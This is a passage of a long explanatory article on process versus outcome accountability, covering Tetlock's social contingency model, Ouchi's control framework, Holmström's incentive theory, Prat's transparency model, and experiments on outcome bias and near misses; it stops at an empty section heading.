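# Process accountability and outcome accountability in organizations, forecasting and AI risk assessment

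## What it means to answer for process or for outcome

Process accountability and outcome accountability are two ways of making people answer for their judgments. Under process accountability, an evaluator looks at how someone reached a judgment, regardless of the result, while under outcome accountability the evaluator looks at the result, regardless of the method. Psychologists have compared the two in experiments since at least the early 1990s. Managers and officials have also argued about them in many fields. *Process Versus Outcome Accountability* (Patil, Vieider and Tetlock, 2014) lists public schools, health care, auditing, sales and intelligence analysis.

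Suppose a forecaster gives a 75% chance that two governments will sign a treaty by the end of the year, and they don't sign. She may have looked up how often such talks succeed, read the reports from both capitals and revised her number as news came in, or she may have skimmed one headline and guessed. An evaluator who looks only at the result gives her the same bad mark in either case. An evaluator who looks only at the method praises careful work and faults careless work, whether or not the governments signed. Each approach has some merit. Forecasts of 75% should fail one time in four, so a single failure is weak evidence against the forecaster. But careful-looking work that keeps missing is of little use, and an evaluator who never checks results won't discover the pattern.

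Evaluators who hold forecasters accountable for outcomes often score probability forecasts with the Brier score. It is the sum, over all possible answers, of the squared difference between the probability the forecaster gave and what happened (1 if that answer came true, 0 if not). With two possible answers, the score runs from 0 (best) to 2 (worst). In *Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty*, Chang, Atanasov and colleagues (2017) give the example of a 75% forecast that comes true, which scores (1 − 0.75)² + (0 − 0.25)² = 0.125. If the event does not happen, the same forecast scores (0 − 0.75)² + (1 − 0.25)² = 1.125, which is nine times as bad. A 50% forecast scores 0.5 either way.

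The rule rewards honesty only on average. If the true chance of an event is p and the forecaster says q, her average score over many such questions is 2(q − p)² + 2p(1 − p). She minimizes it by reporting the true chance, which brings the first term to zero. The second term reflects the unpredictability of the event itself, which no forecast can reduce. With a true chance of 75%, an honest forecaster averages 0.375, while one who exaggerates to 95% averages 0.455. On any single question, though, the exaggerator will probably score better, because the event happens three times in four, and when it does he scores 0.005 against her 0.125.

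### What counts as accountability

In *Accounting for the effects of accountability*, Lerner and Tetlock (1999) defined accountability as the expectation, stated or implied, that one may have to justify one's beliefs, feelings and actions to others. Sluga, in the doctoral dissertation *Hour of Judgment*, calls this the definition that psychologists quote most often. He adds that other scholars don't require justification, only that someone will evaluate a person's conduct and may reward or punish it. For example, a trader whose bonus depends on his profits may never have to explain a trade, but he still seems accountable. The research covers both cases, so accountability here means the expectation that one may have to justify one's judgments or actions to others, or that others will reward or punish one for them.

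Tetlock and Mellers (2011), in *Structuring Accountability Systems in Organizations*, break accountability into several questions: who must answer to whom, for what, under which ground rules, and with what consequences for passing or failing. The contrast between process and outcome concerns only the "for what", but experimenters who set out to vary that part have often varied others too.

Chang and colleagues describe process accountability as a continuum from tight to loose. At the tight end, as on an assembly line, rules specify every step of the job. At the loose end, the evaluator asks people to explain their reasoning and reveals as little as possible about what good reasoning would look like. Professional guidelines fall in between. For example, a trainee physician seeing a new patient has a list of things to consider but must decide which of them matter.

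Laboratory experiments mostly use the loose form. *Testing Education and Accountability as Moderators of the Self-Interest Bias* describes an experiment on how people judge the character of others. The researchers told one group at the outset that they would ask for their impressions of the other participants, later reminded them that they would have to justify their reasons, and then had them write out their justifications. They told the comparison group that their answers would stay anonymous and that the researchers would not see them. People at work are seldom in the first group's position. Patil and colleagues object that organizations usually have well-defined norms about good procedure and teach them to newcomers, whereas participants in most of the experiments did not know what their evaluators considered good procedure. If a benefit comes from having to guess the standard, it may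 not last once the standard is written down.

Researchers have used the term "outcome accountability" just as loosely. Some ask people to justify their results. Sluga describes a negotiation study in which participants had to write a report on the deal they had reached and on whether their company could accept it. Others only score the result. In an investment experiment by Dalla Via and colleagues, which Sluga also describes, participants learned that their evaluation would depend only on how close their decision came to the best one. *Balancing Fairness and Efficiency* reports a third approach, in which Pitesa and Thau had people make simulated investments and led them to expect that they would have to explain to the experimenter the outcome they anticipated, not one that had already occurred.

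These differences make the comparisons hard to interpret. Participants under process accountability typically expected an interview about how they had thought, and Patil and colleagues suspect that this made them feel like valued contributors. Participants under outcome accountability often met no interviewer and received a bonus if they did well. The wording may also matter, because "we ask that you explain" is a request and "you will be required to explain" is a demand. If one group felt respected and the other did not, a gap in performance between them may have little to do with whether they answered for process or outcome. Patil and colleagues consider this explanation plausible but do not claim to have shown it.

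Most organizations mix the two. Under hybrid accountability an evaluator judges people on both method and result, with stated weights. Tetlock and Mellers give a looser example from banking, where some firms reward traders for the return they earn on the firm's capital but also cap the risks they may take. A trader who makes a great deal of money by breaking the risk limits can lose his job for it. (Strictly speaking this is a limit and not a weight, but the trader answers for both things.)

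AI developers sometimes reward a model during training for its reasoning steps rather than its final answer. This practice has a similar name to process accountability, but it adjusts software and does not make a person answer to anyone.

### The social contingency model

The most influential psychological account of how accountability affects people's thinking is the social contingency model, which Philip Tetlock proposed in 1985. He pictured the decision-maker as a kind of politician. According to Psych Safety's *Accountability*, a summary of his essay, the model's main assumptions are that people want the approval and respect of those they answer to and that, other things being equal, they prefer to get it with as little mental work as possible. How they respond depends on what they know about their audience and whether they have already taken a position.

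If people know what the audience thinks and have not yet committed themselves, they conform, because agreeing is the easy way to win approval. If they do not know what the audience thinks, they must prepare for objections from any side, so they look for weak points in their own reasoning before anyone else can. Tetlock called this pre-emptive self-criticism. If they have already taken a position and must now defend it, backing down would look weak, so they harden their position by looking for reasons why they were right. This is called defensive bolstering.

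Tetlock, Skitka and Boettger (1989), in *Social and Cognitive Strategies for Coping With Accountability*, tested all of this in one experiment with 325 people. Participants considered four disputed policies: affirmative action quotas, university tuition, a freeze on nuclear weapons and capital punishment. Some believed that their answers were anonymous. The rest expected to justify their opinions to another participant in a recorded conversation, and heard either that this person was liberal, or that this person was conservative, or nothing about the person's views. Half of the participants wrote down their thoughts before marking their position on a scale, and half marked their position first. Two coders then rated the thoughts for complexity from 1 to 7. A score of 1 went to a flat, one-sided statement, a 3 to someone who saw two sides without connecting them, and higher scores to those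 who worked out how the sides bear on each other. The average scores were these:

| Audience | Thoughts written before taking a position | Thoughts written after taking a position |
|---|---|---|
| None (anonymous) | 1.56 | 1.64 |
| Views unknown | 2.05 | 1.39 |
| Liberal | 1.66 | 1.32 |
| Conservative | 1.76 | 1.47 |

An audience with unknown views made people think in more complex ways, but only if they thought before taking a position. After they had taken one, every kind of audience made their thinking simpler than the anonymous group's. Participants also conformed to the views they expected their audience to hold. On a 7-point scale where higher numbers are more liberal, the anonymous participants who wrote their thoughts first averaged 4.80, those who expected a liberal audience averaged 5.49, and those who expected a conservative one averaged 4.37.

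People who marked their position straight away did not reliably shift towards their audience, which counts against the idea that conformity is the lazy response. Tetlock and colleagues concluded that participants who shifted had made an effort to see the issue as the other person would. Taking a position simplified thinking only when participants also had an audience, and anonymous participants scored about the same whether they marked their position first or later.

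The differences are also small in absolute terms. The best group averaged about 2 on a scale that goes up to 7, so even these people did little weighing of trade-offs. The experiment also could not show that more complex thinking improved anyone's judgment, because answers to questions such as whether capital punishment is fair cannot be scored for accuracy. In some tasks the extra thought does harm. Tetlock and Mellers cite an experiment by Tetlock and Boettger in which accountability made people easier to distract with information of little diagnostic value. People who try to anticipate every possible objection may give weight to irrelevant facts.

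The effect of accountability also depends on when people learn that they are accountable, not just on when they commit to a position. In the 1989 experiment, everyone who would have to justify an opinion knew it before taking a position. In an earlier study by Tetlock, participants judged a murder case, and accountability made them less inclined to read the evidence through their first impressions. Psych Safety reports that this held only for those who knew they were accountable before they saw the evidence.

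Audience effects also appear among professionals. *Do the Right Thing* studied account, research and creative staff from several advertising agencies in a simulated meeting about an advertisement. Accountability could lead them to stress whatever was acceptable to the people they answered to, rather than the most accurate information. Sluga gives an everyday example: managers who must answer to their subordinates tend to rate them too generously, because the managers know which rating a subordinate would like.

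Drawing on this work, Tetlock told Government Executive (2017) that most forms of accountability do not improve judgment. He said the form that helps is "predecisional accountability to an unknown audience", in which people know in advance that they will have to answer to someone they respect, do not know that person's views, and feel no pressure to justify what they said or did before.

The model does not distinguish between process and outcome accountability, but it suggests why the two might differ in practice. Having to justify a bad result produces bolstering, because the person is defending a choice she can no longer change. People become self-critical when they know beforehand that they will have to explain their reasoning to an evaluator who has not said what he wants to hear. By the same logic, tight process accountability should lose much of this benefit, because people can learn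 from a detailed procedure what the evaluator wants and simply comply. Patil and colleagues likewise warn that, in organizations with poor practices, strict process accountability may get people to conform to them.

### The received view

For a long time, most researchers who compared the two held that process accountability improves judgment while outcome accountability makes people anxious and defensive. They expected a process advantage, meaning better average performance under process accountability than under outcome accountability. Chang and colleagues, who set out to qualify this view, trace it through several studies. Simonson and Staw (1992) linked outcome accountability to putting more money into failing investments, Siegel-Jacobs and Yates (1996) to less complex thinking, and Brtek and Motowidlo (2002) to less attentive judgment. Sluga cites scholars who drew on this research to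 advise the regulators of financial audits and the designers of public-sector oversight.

The reasons behind the view are less settled than the view itself. Siegel-Jacobs and Yates suggested that outcome accountability causes more stress, because people can fail through no fault of their own. They also suggested that demanding results doesn't tell people how to get them, much like shouting "get a hit" at a batter. Sluga finds neither explanation convincing. He knows of only one study that measured stress, and it found similar levels under both kinds of accountability. The form of process accountability that tends to outperform outcome accountability also offers hardly any guidance, since it asks people to explain their reasoning to an evaluator whose standards are unstated. He finds more support for the idea that process accountability makes people take in more information and think it over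 more deliberately, although some of that evidence conflicts too. On his reading, the advantage of process accountability is a generalization from experimental results, not a consequence of a well-understood mechanism. That makes it hard to predict where it will stop holding.

Later evidence is mixed. *The effects of process and outcome accountability on judgment process and performance* (De Langhe, van Osselaer and Wierenga, 2011) reports three studies in which people made judgments from several cues. Process accountability had a consistent advantage over outcome accountability in simple tasks, but not in more complex ones. Schulz-Hardt and colleagues failed to replicate Simonson and Staw's result. In a ten-month forecasting tournament, Chang and colleagues found that forecasters under outcome accountability were more accurate than those under process accountability.

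## What theory says about when to judge by method and when by result

Tetlock's model describes how people react when they expect someone to judge them. Organization theorists and economists instead asked what an evaluator can observe and how much the evaluator can learn from it about the person being judged.

### Four kinds of task

The organization theorist William Ouchi spent two years working with the parts division of a large company. Its purchasing department had 22 employees and bought about 100,000 different items a year from some 3,000 manufacturers. The warehouse operation that stored and shipped the items had about 1,400 employees, of whom 150 were managers. In *A Conceptual Framework for the Design of Organizational Control Mechanisms*, Ouchi (1979) attributed much of this gap to the cost of supervision. Manufacturers bid against each other, so a purchasing manager could check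 an agent's work by looking at the price. A warehouse foreman had no such figure, so he watched people work, enforced written rules and checked each worker's output at the end of the day.

Ouchi's general scheme depends on whether the evaluator knows which methods produce good results, and whether the evaluator can measure the results. This gives four combinations, each with one of his examples:

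| | Good method is known | Good method is not known |
|---|---|---|
| Results are easy to measure | Judge either one (the Apollo moon program) | Judge results (a fashion boutique) |
| Results are hard to measure | Judge method (a tin-can plant) | Judge neither; choose and train people carefully (a research laboratory) |

In a tin-can plant, a manager who sees every step done correctly knows the cans are good without inspecting them. Nobody can write down the rules for choosing dresses that will sell, but a boutique can measure each buyer's sales, profit margins and leftover stock. Apollo's managers could both specify every step of the mission and see whether the capsule came back. Ouchi argued that they should supervise the steps, because they could not tolerate even one failure.

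Research laboratories are hard to judge by either method or result, because no set of rules leads reliably to a discovery and it may take decades for anyone to appreciate an obscure one. Ouchi thought that such organizations fall back on what he called clan control. They hire a select few whose long training has taught them the values of their profession, and they keep up rituals such as seminars, conferences and journal articles that remind everyone of those values. He warned that an organization that insists on measuring performance it cannot measure well will probably reward a narrow range of harmful behavior. But clan control needs a stable membership, outsiders cannot easily learn how it works, and Ouchi conceded that it can drift far off course before anyone corrects it.

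Forecasters can fall into different cells of this table. Those who predict events a few months away are in much the same position as the boutique's buyers, because the results are soon known, while those who estimate the chance of a catastrophe this century are closer to the laboratory scientist.

Whether a method counts as known may also depend on who is judging the work. *The Management of Complex Tasks in Organizations*, which is about overseeing information-systems projects, proposes that knowledge of the task helps determine which kind of control organizations use. An experienced programmer can probably judge a colleague's approach even when a general manager can only check whether the software works.

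Eisenhardt (1985), in *Control*, tested part of this scheme by surveying 54 specialty stores in a shopping center in the San Francisco Bay Area. She counted a salary or hourly wage as judging salespeople by behavior, and any pay that included commission as judging them by results. She expected stores to pay salaries where the selling job was routine, where managers could easily watch their staff, where commissions were expensive to administer and where the trade was risky. The last prediction comes from economics. A commission makes employees bear some of the risk of bad luck, and an employer usually has to pay them extra to accept it.

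A statistical model with these four factors correctly sorted 83% of the stores, whereas guessing that every store paid salaries would have been right for 61%. How routine the job was mattered most and the riskiness of the trade least. Eisenhardt did not compare the sales of stores that followed the theory with those of stores that ignored it, so this is evidence about what stores do rather than what works. She assumed that competition pushes stores towards efficient pay. She also fitted the model to the same stores that it sorted, which tends to overstate a model's accuracy.

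Eisenhardt noticed that the stores that paid commission broke a popular rule of management, that people should answer only for what they control. Their salespeople usually did not choose the stock, set the prices or plan the advertising, but their pay depended on sales.

### The informativeness principle

*Moral hazard and observability* (Holmström, 1979) models a principal who hires an agent but cannot see how hard the agent works. The principal sees only a result, which depends partly on effort and partly on luck. With a fixed wage, the agent has no financial reason to work hard, but if pay depends on the result, the agent bears risk. The best contract balances the incentive to work against the risk to the agent.

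In his Nobel lecture, *Pay For Performance and Beyond* (Holmström, 2016), he explained the simplest case, in which the agent chooses between high and low effort. If the principal wants high effort, the best payment s(x) for a result x satisfies

1/u′(s(x)) = λ + μ[1 − f_L(x)/f_H(x)]

Here u′ is the value to the agent of one more dollar, and f_H(x) and f_L(x) measure how likely the result is under high and low effort. The constants λ and μ are set so that the agent will accept the job and choose to work hard. The left side rises with pay because an extra dollar is worth less to someone who already has more. The agent therefore earns more than a flat wage when the result is more likely under high effort and less when it is more likely under low effort, so the size of the result affects pay only as evidence about effort.

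Now suppose that the principal also receives a second signal y, such as a report on the agent's methods. The principal can ignore it if

f(x, y | e) = g(x | e) · h(y | x)

where e is effort. The formula means that, once the principal knows the result, effort has no further bearing on what the report contains. Otherwise the report adds information, and a contract that uses it can make both parties better off. This is the informativeness principle: a signal is worth using if and only if it adds something to what the evaluator already knows about what the person did. It holds however noisy the signal is, as long as collecting and using it is free.

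For example, if locking the doors makes a burglary less likely but doesn't affect how much is stolen, the size of the loss gives an insurer no further evidence of the policyholder's care. Under the best policy, the policyholder then pays a fixed amount for any break-in and the insurer covers the rest. In another of Holmström's examples, a repairman looks after some parts of a machine but not others. His pay should depend on how long the machine runs and, if the machine's owner can find out, on which part failed.

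The principle therefore gives no general preference for process or outcome accountability. An evaluator should not ignore a result just because luck affected it, or an assessment of method just because it is subjective. Holmström pointed out, however, that the principle shows only that a signal has some value, not how much. *Moral Hazard Severity and Contract Design* adds another limit. If an agent must both work on a project and report honestly when it is finished, whether a measure belongs in the contract also depends on how serious the conflict of interest is.

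### How much weight each deserves

An invented example gives an idea of the amounts. It is about estimating people's skill, which is a simpler problem than motivating them, but in both problems the weight given to a piece of evidence depends on how much information it adds.

Suppose that skill varies between people with a variance of 1, and that the average person scores 0. An evaluator rates each person's process once, with an error whose standard deviation is 1.5. Each outcome also reflects skill, plus luck with a standard deviation of 3. If all of these errors are independent, the evaluator should weight each source by the inverse of its error variance. For n outcomes, the weights that give the smallest average squared error are:

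Weight on the process rating = (1/1.5²) / (1 + 1/1.5² + n/3²)

Weight on the average outcome = (n/3²) / (1 + 1/1.5² + n/3²)

The 1 in the denominator represents what the evaluator knew at the start, which is that most people are near the average.

| Number of outcomes | Weight on process rating | Weight on average outcome | Weight left on "probably average" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.29 | 0.07 | 0.64 |
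| 4 | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.53 |
| 16 | 0.14 | 0.55 | 0.31 |

An analyst might have a process rating of 2, which is very good, but outcomes that average −1. After one outcome, the evaluator should estimate her skill at 0.5, which is above average. If the outcomes still average −1 after sixteen, the estimate is about −0.3. The rating and the average outcome count equally after four outcomes because the luck in one outcome is twice as large as the error in the rating, and the number of outcomes needed is the square of that ratio. If luck were three times as large as the error, they would count equally after nine outcomes.

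The calculation can go wrong in two ways. First, outcomes often share the same luck. Someone who predicts whether each of sixteen countries will cut interest rates may be wrong about most of them because of one unexpected recession. If the luck in any two outcomes has a correlation of ρ, then n outcomes are worth only n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent ones. With a correlation of 0.2, sixteen outcomes are worth four independent ones, so the process rating should count as much as the whole track record. At the same correlation, even a thousand outcomes would be worth fewer than five independent ones.

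One remedy is to compare people who faced the same luck. Holmström notes that other people's results help to separate an agent's effort from outside events. If every forecaster missed a recession, missing it is weak evidence about any one of them. But he adds that comparing colleagues can discourage them from cooperating. It can also distort decisions. For example, if an oil company fully removed the effect of oil prices from its executives' pay, they would have less reason to consider those prices when they invest.

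The second problem is that a process rating may measure the wrong thing. Suppose evaluators reward confident writing, which is unrelated to skill. Four of them will then make the same error as one. Someone who treats the four ratings as independent evidence will give their average a weight of 0.62 after one outcome, when the weight should still be only 0.29. The evaluators' agreement won't reveal the mistake, because they all share the same bias. The mistake can be found only by checking the ratings against outcomes or other evidence without that bias.

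Investigating someone's method also costs money. Holmström observed that an evaluator can save some of it by investigating only after a bad result, or only at random, and still gain from the information. Many organizations review a decision only after it has gone badly, which assumes that reviewers who know the result can still judge the method fairly.

### What happens when people respond to the measure

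These weights also assume that ratings and outcomes keep the same meaning after people learn that their pay or reputation depends on them, but often they don't. Any measure is a proxy for what the evaluator cares about, and people can sometimes improve the proxy without improving the thing itself.

Holmström and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, modeled a job with several parts, only some of which the employer can measure well. Their main example was a proposal to pay teachers according to their students' test scores. Supporters argued that teachers would work harder, while opponents argued that teachers would drill basic skills at the expense of curiosity, creative thinking and writing, and that even a fixed salary would be better. The opponents' objection makes sense when working more on one task makes it harder to work on another, because a reward for the first then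 draws time away from the second. It makes little sense in the standard economic model, which has only one kind of effort.

Holmström works through a case with two tasks, quantity and quality. The employer can measure quantity perfectly but quality only with error. If the two compete for the worker's time, the employer should pay less for quantity than it is worth, because the worker then gives up less pay by spending time on quality. If quality is essential and the employer cannot measure it at all, the employer should pay no bonus for quantity. This assumes that people will do a reasonable amount of work without a bonus, which is plausible for many teachers and researchers but not for everyone.

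The original informativeness principle dealt with a single kind of effort, so it doesn't rule out ignoring a perfect measure of part of the job, as the employer does here. When a job takes several kinds of effort, using a very accurate measure of one part can still do harm, because people neglect other parts to score better on it.

The same reasoning applies to judging people by process. Imagine a risk analyst who can put effort into checking her assumptions (e₁) or into making her report look thorough (e₂). Her employer benefits only from the checking, but her process score is e₁ + e₂. Holmström uses a measure of this form to illustrate manipulation. We can calculate the damage if we also assume that each kind of effort costs the analyst half its square and that she earns α for each point of her score. She will then choose e₁ = e₂ = α. The employer gains α from the checking and her effort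 costs α² in total, so the net benefit is α − α². It is greatest when α is 0.5. At α = 1 it is zero, because the checking is worth 0.5 more than it costs and the polish costs 0.5.

This example involves no luck and the score contains no error, so scoring the same features more carefully would not help. The employer needs either a better measure or a weaker reward. Patil and colleagues report a similar complaint from supporters of outcome accountability, who say process accountability easily turns into ritual and gives people an excuse when things go badly. But outcome measures can have the same problem. Holmström cites the American bank Wells Fargo, where managers under pressure to meet sales targets opened accounts customers had not asked for. Rewarding people for an accurate score can also draw effort away from other work. A forecaster paid only for her Brier score has little reason to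 write up evidence that would help her colleagues.

Holmström and Milgrom suggest some ways to limit the damage. One is to have one person do the tasks that are easy to measure and another do the rest. The employer can then offer the first person strong incentives without drawing anyone away from the second person's work. Another is to restrict competing activities directly instead of offering stronger incentives for the main work. A third is to weaken the incentives.

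### When watching decisions makes people conform

*The Wrong Kind of Transparency* (Prat 2005) distinguishes between observing an expert's decision and observing its consequences. Observing the decision can backfire because experts want to be thought able. If they know the evaluator will see their decision, they have a reason to ignore their private information and do what people would expect an able expert to do. Prat explains that this worsens decisions and makes it harder for the evaluator to tell who is able.

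A simplified example, again with invented numbers, shows how this works. An adviser must say whether a bill will pass, and everyone knows that 70% of such bills do. Half of all advisers are able, but no adviser knows whether she is. Able advisers' private information is always right, and other advisers' is right 60% of the time, so on average an adviser's information is right 80% of the time. If her information points to failure, the bill has a 63% chance of failing, so she should say that it will fail.

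Suppose the adviser's employer sees only her answer and never checks whether the bill passed. If all advisers were honest, the able ones would answer "pass" 70% of the time and the others 54%. An employer who heard "pass" should then put the chance that the adviser is able at 56%, and one who heard "fail" should put it at 39%. An adviser who cares only about her reputation will therefore say "pass" whatever her information suggests. Once all advisers do this, their answers are right 70% of the time instead of 80%, and the employer learns nothing about who is able.

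Now suppose the employer sees only whether she was right. The chance that she is able rises to 62.5% if she was right and falls to zero if she was wrong, because able advisers are never wrong. An adviser whose information points to failure now protects her reputation by saying "fail", since that is more likely to be correct. With these numbers, she would also be honest if the employer saw both her answer and the result. Prat's 2002 working paper describes the two kinds of observation as complementary, which fits this example, since seeing her answer did harm only when the employer couldn't check it against the result.

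Observing experts' decisions doesn't always lead them to conform. Prat derived a condition on the expert's information that determines whether observing decisions does harm. For example, if less able advisers almost never noticed when a bill was in trouble, predicting that it would fail would be a sign of ability, and advisers would have no reason to hide that prediction.

The "action" in Prat's model is the decision itself, not the reasoning behind it, so his result is not a general argument against process accountability. An adviser who is asked for reasons can share her private information, such as that two committee members told her they had changed their minds. If the evaluator can check this, an unusual answer need not damage her reputation. But the evaluator can't check a hunch from long experience, and a less able adviser could claim to have the same one. An adviser relying on such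 a hunch therefore has a reason to give both the answer and the arguments that people expect from an able adviser.

Prat's model therefore fits best where evaluators compare people's choices with what good professionals usually do and rarely learn the results. That describes some organizations better than most laboratory experiments, which left the evaluator's standards unstated. But hiding the evaluator's opinion doesn't entirely remove the pressure to conform. In the example above, the employer has no view about the bill, but the adviser still conforms because she knows which answer able advisers usually give.

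## How knowing the result distorts judgments of a decision

In Prat's model, an employer does better if he can check an adviser's answer against what happened. But people who know how a decision turned out find it hard to judge how well someone made it, so a review of process can unintentionally turn into a review of the outcome. Psychologists call it outcome bias when evaluators rate the quality of a decision by its result, although the result adds nothing to what they already know about how the person made it.

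*Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation* (Baron and Hershey, 1988) coined the term "outcome bias" and demonstrated the bias in five experiments with students. In the first, 20 students rated 15 medical decisions. One case was about a 55-year-old man who had stopped working because of chest pain. A bypass operation would relieve the pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients die from it. His physician decided to operate. Students rated the thinking behind this decision from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct), with 0 meaning that operating and not operating were equally good choices. The same students read two versions of the case at different points in the questionnaire. Their average rating was 0.85 when the operation succeeded and −0.05 when the patient died.

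Across all seven matched pairs of cases, students rated successes 0.70 points higher than failures. They gave the success the higher rating in 44% of comparisons and the failure in 9%. In the rest, they rated both the same, often because they remembered their earlier answer and repeated it.

The researchers asked the last eight students whether the result should have counted. Seven said no and one was unsure, but the seven had still rated successes higher on average. Four of the eight thought they had ignored the results, but all four had rated successes higher, by 0.29 to 1.43 points. Eight is a very small sample, but a later experiment with 29 students had a similar result. In that experiment, Baron and Hershey used only the ratings of students who said that results should not count. These students still rated decisions with good results 2.9 points higher on a scale from −30 to 30. They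 also expected physicians whose decisions had turned out well to be more competent in future, even though the instructions said that other staff performed the operations. These effects were small, about 3 to 5% of the length of the scales.

### A larger replication

Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, repeated the heart case with 692 people recruited online, after registering their hypotheses and analysis in advance. Each person read only one version, so nobody could copy an earlier answer. The average ratings, on the same scale from −3 to 3, were:

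| Who decided to operate | Study | Operation succeeded | Patient died |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physician | Baron and Hershey | 0.85 | −0.05 |
| Physician | Aiyer and colleagues | 1.81 | 0.45 |
| Patient | Baron and Hershey | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| Patient | Aiyer and colleagues | 1.76 | 0.90 |

In the replication, the gap was 1.10 standard deviations for physicians' decisions and 0.77 for patients' decisions. In the original, the gaps were 0.53 and 0.21, but the change of design makes the results hard to compare. Even after a death, the average participant thought that operating had been slightly better than not operating.

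Most of the students whom Baron and Hershey questioned thought that results shouldn't count, but most people in the larger replication thought they should. Their average answer was above 4 on a scale from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely yes). Only 44 people said that results should not count, and they showed the bias too. The gap was 0.64 standard deviations, but with so few people the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 0.21 to 1.08. So most participants in the replication were not breaking a rule they accepted. An organization that wants its reviewers to ignore results may first have to persuade them that results shouldn't count.

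Neither study included a version of the heart case without a result, so the ratings can't show whether success made the decision look better or death made it look worse.

### When a result is fair evidence

Evaluators seldom know everything the decision-maker knew, and the result can be evidence about what they don't know. Baron and Hershey accept that people who know only the outcome can reasonably suspect that a disaster, such as a space-shuttle accident, came from a bad decision.

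A hypothetical example shows how much a result should affect the judgment of a decision. Suppose half of a hospital's surgeons check each patient carefully before operating, and 8% of their patients die. The other half don't check, and 16% of their patients die. If a patient dies and the hospital's director knows nothing else, the chance that the surgeon was careless rises from 50% to 67%. If the patient survives, it falls only to 48%. The director should therefore think worse of a surgeon after a death, but hardly any better of one after a success. If the director already knows that the surgeon checked this patient carefully, the death should not change the director's judgment of the surgeon.

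An experiment can therefore demonstrate bias only if the evaluator knows everything relevant that the decision-maker knew. The medical cases do not fully ensure this, because the 8% risk is an average and readers may suspect that the physician knew, or should have known, something more about this patient. In both studies, the result affected readers' judgments more when the physician decided than when the patient did, as one would expect if readers were guessing at the physician's private knowledge. But they may also have held physicians to a stricter standard because the physician was risking someone else's life.

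Baron and Hershey's gambling cases deal with this objection better. Forty students read about a man who could take $200 or an 80% chance of winning $300. The instructions said that a fair roulette wheel would settle the gamble and that the man knew nothing more than the students did. On a scale from −30 to 30, they rated his decision to gamble at 7.5 if he won and −6.5 if he lost. They also rated his decision to take the $200 higher if the gamble would have lost (15.1) than if it would have won (9.3).

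In Baron and Hershey's last experiment, the bias favored the worse decision-maker. They asked 111 students to imagine that a classmate was choosing decks for both of them, and that each would win $20 if the top card was red. One deck had 26 red and 26 black cards, and the other had an unknown mixture. In one version, the classmate drew from the unknown deck first and then switched to the ordinary one. Switching made sense after a black card, which suggested that the unknown deck held few red ones, but not after a red card. The classmate who lost both times had therefore decided better than the one who won both times. But after two wins, 13 students became more willing to let the classmate choose for them again and 1 became less willing. After two losses, 3 became more willing and 12 became less willing. About half of each group did not change their minds.

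Baron and Hershey give two reasons to punish someone for a bad result even when that person's reasoning was sound. It is usually hard to establish what the person knew, and a general rule of punishing worse consequences more severely may set a clearer precedent for others. These reasons may justify some penalties, but they don't justify rating the person's thinking as worse, as the students did.

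### Paying to punish bad luck

Nobody in the earlier studies lost money by judging badly. For *Understanding Outcome Bias*, Brownback and Kuhn (2019) ran an experiment with real payments. The principal won $6 if a die roll matched one of her winning numbers. She started with one number, and the agent's effort consisted of buying her up to four more at 50 cents each. She saw exactly how many he had bought and whether she had won. She could then reduce his earnings by up to $4, paying 25 cents for each dollar she deducted. The players changed partners at random after every round.

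Once the principal knew how many numbers the agent had bought, she could learn nothing more about him from the roll of the die. But winning reduced his punishment by $0.67 on average, nearly as much as buying two extra numbers, which reduced it by $0.36 each. Punishment in turn affected how many numbers agents bought in the next round. An extra dollar of punishment led agents who had bought fewer than four numbers to buy slightly more (0.12 of a number on average), but led those who had already bought all four to buy fewer.

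Principals may punish bad luck because they are disappointed at losing $6 or resent an agent who is now richer than they are. To test this, Brownback and Kuhn had 99 outsiders, whose own earnings did not depend on the die, decide on punishments at a small cost to themselves. The outsiders punished agents $0.28 less when the principal won, and $0.20 less for each number the agent had bought. Relative to the usual variation in effort, luck influenced the outsiders as much as it influenced the principals.

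Another 100 people saw what an agent had bought in one round and whether the principal had won. They guessed how many numbers the agent bought on average over the whole experiment, and earned an extra dollar if they came within 0.1. Their guesses were 0.16 higher if the principal had won. These people punished nobody and were paid for accuracy, so they seem to have believed that lucky agents worked harder. Such beliefs probably explain only part of the punishment, because luck affected the guesses about a third as much as one extra number did, but affected the outsiders' punishments 1.4 times as much as one extra number did.

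Rewarding luck may also change which options agents choose. Loewenfeld (2025), in *Outcome bias and risk taking in a principal agent setting*, planned an experiment on whether such rewards can lead agents to pick a clearly inferior option. In an invented example, option A pays $6 if a die shows 1, and otherwise a dollar less than the number rolled. Option B pays ten cents less than the number rolled. A is better because, when each option's six possible payments are ranked from lowest to highest, each of A's is ten cents more than B's. But B pays more than A on five rolls out of six, so if a principal gives a bonus whenever the agent's choice beats the alternative, the agent will choose B.

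### Near misses

*How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making* (Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin, 2012) defines a near miss as a good outcome that depended on chance, which excludes disasters averted by a heroic last-minute effort. A near miss should count against the decision that led to it, because the same decision could easily have ended in disaster.

In *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, Dillon and Tinsley (2008) had students and NASA staff rate project managers. The participants gave similar ratings to managers whose projects had been saved by luck and managers whose projects had simply succeeded. Dillon and Tinsley argue that organizations fail to learn from near misses because they count them as successes and so feel safer.

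Pilots make the same mistake. PsyPost's *Cognitive psychology research suggests pilots could be learning the wrong lessons* reports a study in which 142 pilots read about fictional pilots who took off into doubtful weather though they weren't qualified to fly by instruments. The participants treated close calls much like safe flights. Reasonable inference from the outcomes can't easily explain this, because a close call should make the weather seem more dangerous than an uneventful flight would.

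Misreading a near miss also distorts later estimates of risk. Suppose a part has come loose on one of a spacecraft's first ten flights, and a loose part has a 50% chance of destroying the craft. A simple estimate of the risk per flight is half of 1/10, or 5%. On the eleventh flight, a part comes loose again but does no damage. The estimate should rise to half of 2/11, or about 9%. A manager who records the flight as an ordinary success will instead lower the estimate to half of 1/11, or about 4.5%.

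Tinsley and colleagues found that people who interpret a near miss as a disaster that did not occur underestimate later dangers and take more risks, according to the abstract reproduced in Schneier's *The Effects of Near Misses on Risk Decision-Making* (2015). Leaders may be able to counteract this. BYU News' *What your company can learn from NASA's tragedies* reports that NASA recognized more of its near misses when leaders emphasized safety over goals such as efficiency, and when they stressed a project's significance. This pattern comes from the agency's records rather than an experiment, so other differences between projects may account for some of it.

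### Rating the decision before the result is known
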